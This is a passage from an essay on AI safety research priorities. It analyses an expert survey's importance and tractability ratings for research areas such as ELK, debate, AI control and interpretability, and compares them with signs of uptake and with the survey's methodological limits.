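The field's record is consistent with researchers favouring tractable problems over important ones, but doesn't establish that they do. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, foundations and strategy account for 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. However, the early period has only nine events, and by the later period language models had given researchers something to experiment on. The record would look much the same whether researchers avoided theory because it was hard or moved to more valuable work.

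Ratings of importance would help to separate these possibilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025.

Experts rated each area's importance by how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving its core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Experts rated tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings. Seventy-six areas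 had at least three ratings on both questions.

The survey includes both Alice's problem and Bob's. Eight experts rated ELK, giving it an average of 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Ten rated debate, giving it 4.10 and 3.50. Like Wentworth, the experts rated ELK as more important and debate as more tractable, but the gaps are so small that one or two different answers could have reversed them.

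There is also no sign of a general trade-off between importance and tractability. Across the 76 areas, the published averages for the two correlate at about 0.5, so experts tended to expect money to help in the areas they thought more important. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or 5 on both questions. If they are right, a field could strongly favour tractable problems without abandoning important ones. Part of the correlation may exist only because people who like an area rate it highly on everything.

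The ratings can also be compared with signs of uptake. In the table, "embedded agency" is the part of agent foundations that studies agents as parts of the world they reason about. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is a version of RLHF in which an AI system supplies the judgements. The output counts and the figure for company staff come from Arb Research's review of 2025, and the staff figure for evaluations comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

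| Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise | Sign of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | Over 100 full-time staff on evaluations of all kinds |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 | 22 outputs on AI control |
| Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 | 4.00 | 19 | Two workshops of its own |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 | £59 million from ARIA |
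| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 | 10 outputs on agent foundations |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | 44 outputs on sparse coding |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 | Over 500 company staff on this and similar training |

Work on evaluations fits the view that the field responds to good reasons, since experts rated it highly on both questions and it has plenty of staff. Training with AI feedback has the lowest ratings in the table, yet it falls within the area that employs the most people. But companies do this work to improve their products, and another $10 million would add little to what they already spend.

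Experts gave embedded agency almost the same ratings as feature and circuit analysis on both questions, yet sparse coding had more than four times as many outputs as agent foundations. Importance and tractability, as the survey defined them, can't explain that difference, but Fujimura's idea of a doable problem can. The survey's tractability question was whether money would bring progress on an area's underlying challenges, while a student wants to know whether a few months' work will produce a paper. An area can score poorly on tractability and still suit a student who needs a paper, and this comparison is the closest the ratings come to showing streetlighting.

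Experts also disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, despite its low average. O'Brien and colleagues report that seven experts' ratings of its importance had an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Most of the experts therefore thought the area was important, and two or three firmly disagreed. A neighbouring area, validating and applying interpretability methods, averaged 4.38 and 4.00 with little disagreement. The experts therefore had far more doubts about feature and circuit analysis than about checking whether interpretability methods work and putting them to use.

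The choice of label also makes a large difference to where cooperative AI ranks. Work on it could fall under multi-agent security, which ranked 8th, or under mechanism design and multi-agent communication, which ranked 64th. Someone could therefore choose a label to support the claim that cooperative AI is overrated or the claim that it is neglected.

### What the ratings can't show

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of experts mainly from researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and asked people to rate the areas they knew. A high rating may therefore reflect a community's confidence in its own work. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how often people rated their own agenda.

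Another problem is that most of these agendas had grown before the survey took place, and growth can change the ratings. An area with many followers has more people willing to call it important. It may also seem less tractable, because an extra $10 million achieves less in an area that already has plenty of people and money. Circuits could therefore have been very tractable in 2021, when people began to join the area, despite a low tractability rating in early 2025.

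The survey also cannot test the sixfold threshold. An expert might give a 5 both to a problem whose solution would prevent one large accident and to one whose solution would prevent human extinction. The scale treats these problems as equal, although Wentworth and Soares care mostly about extinction. The averages of 4.25 for ELK and 4.10 for debate would look the same whether experts thought ELK was slightly more valuable or a hundred times more valuable. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

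The list of areas was unlikely to include problems that nobody had yet described clearly, because O'Brien and colleagues began with a published survey of open problems and revised it with advice from about 15 experts. Respondents suggested 16 more directions. Twenty-nine of the listed areas dropped out for lack of ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The list had no separate entry for chain-of-thought monitorability, the subject of a major position paper four months after the survey closed.
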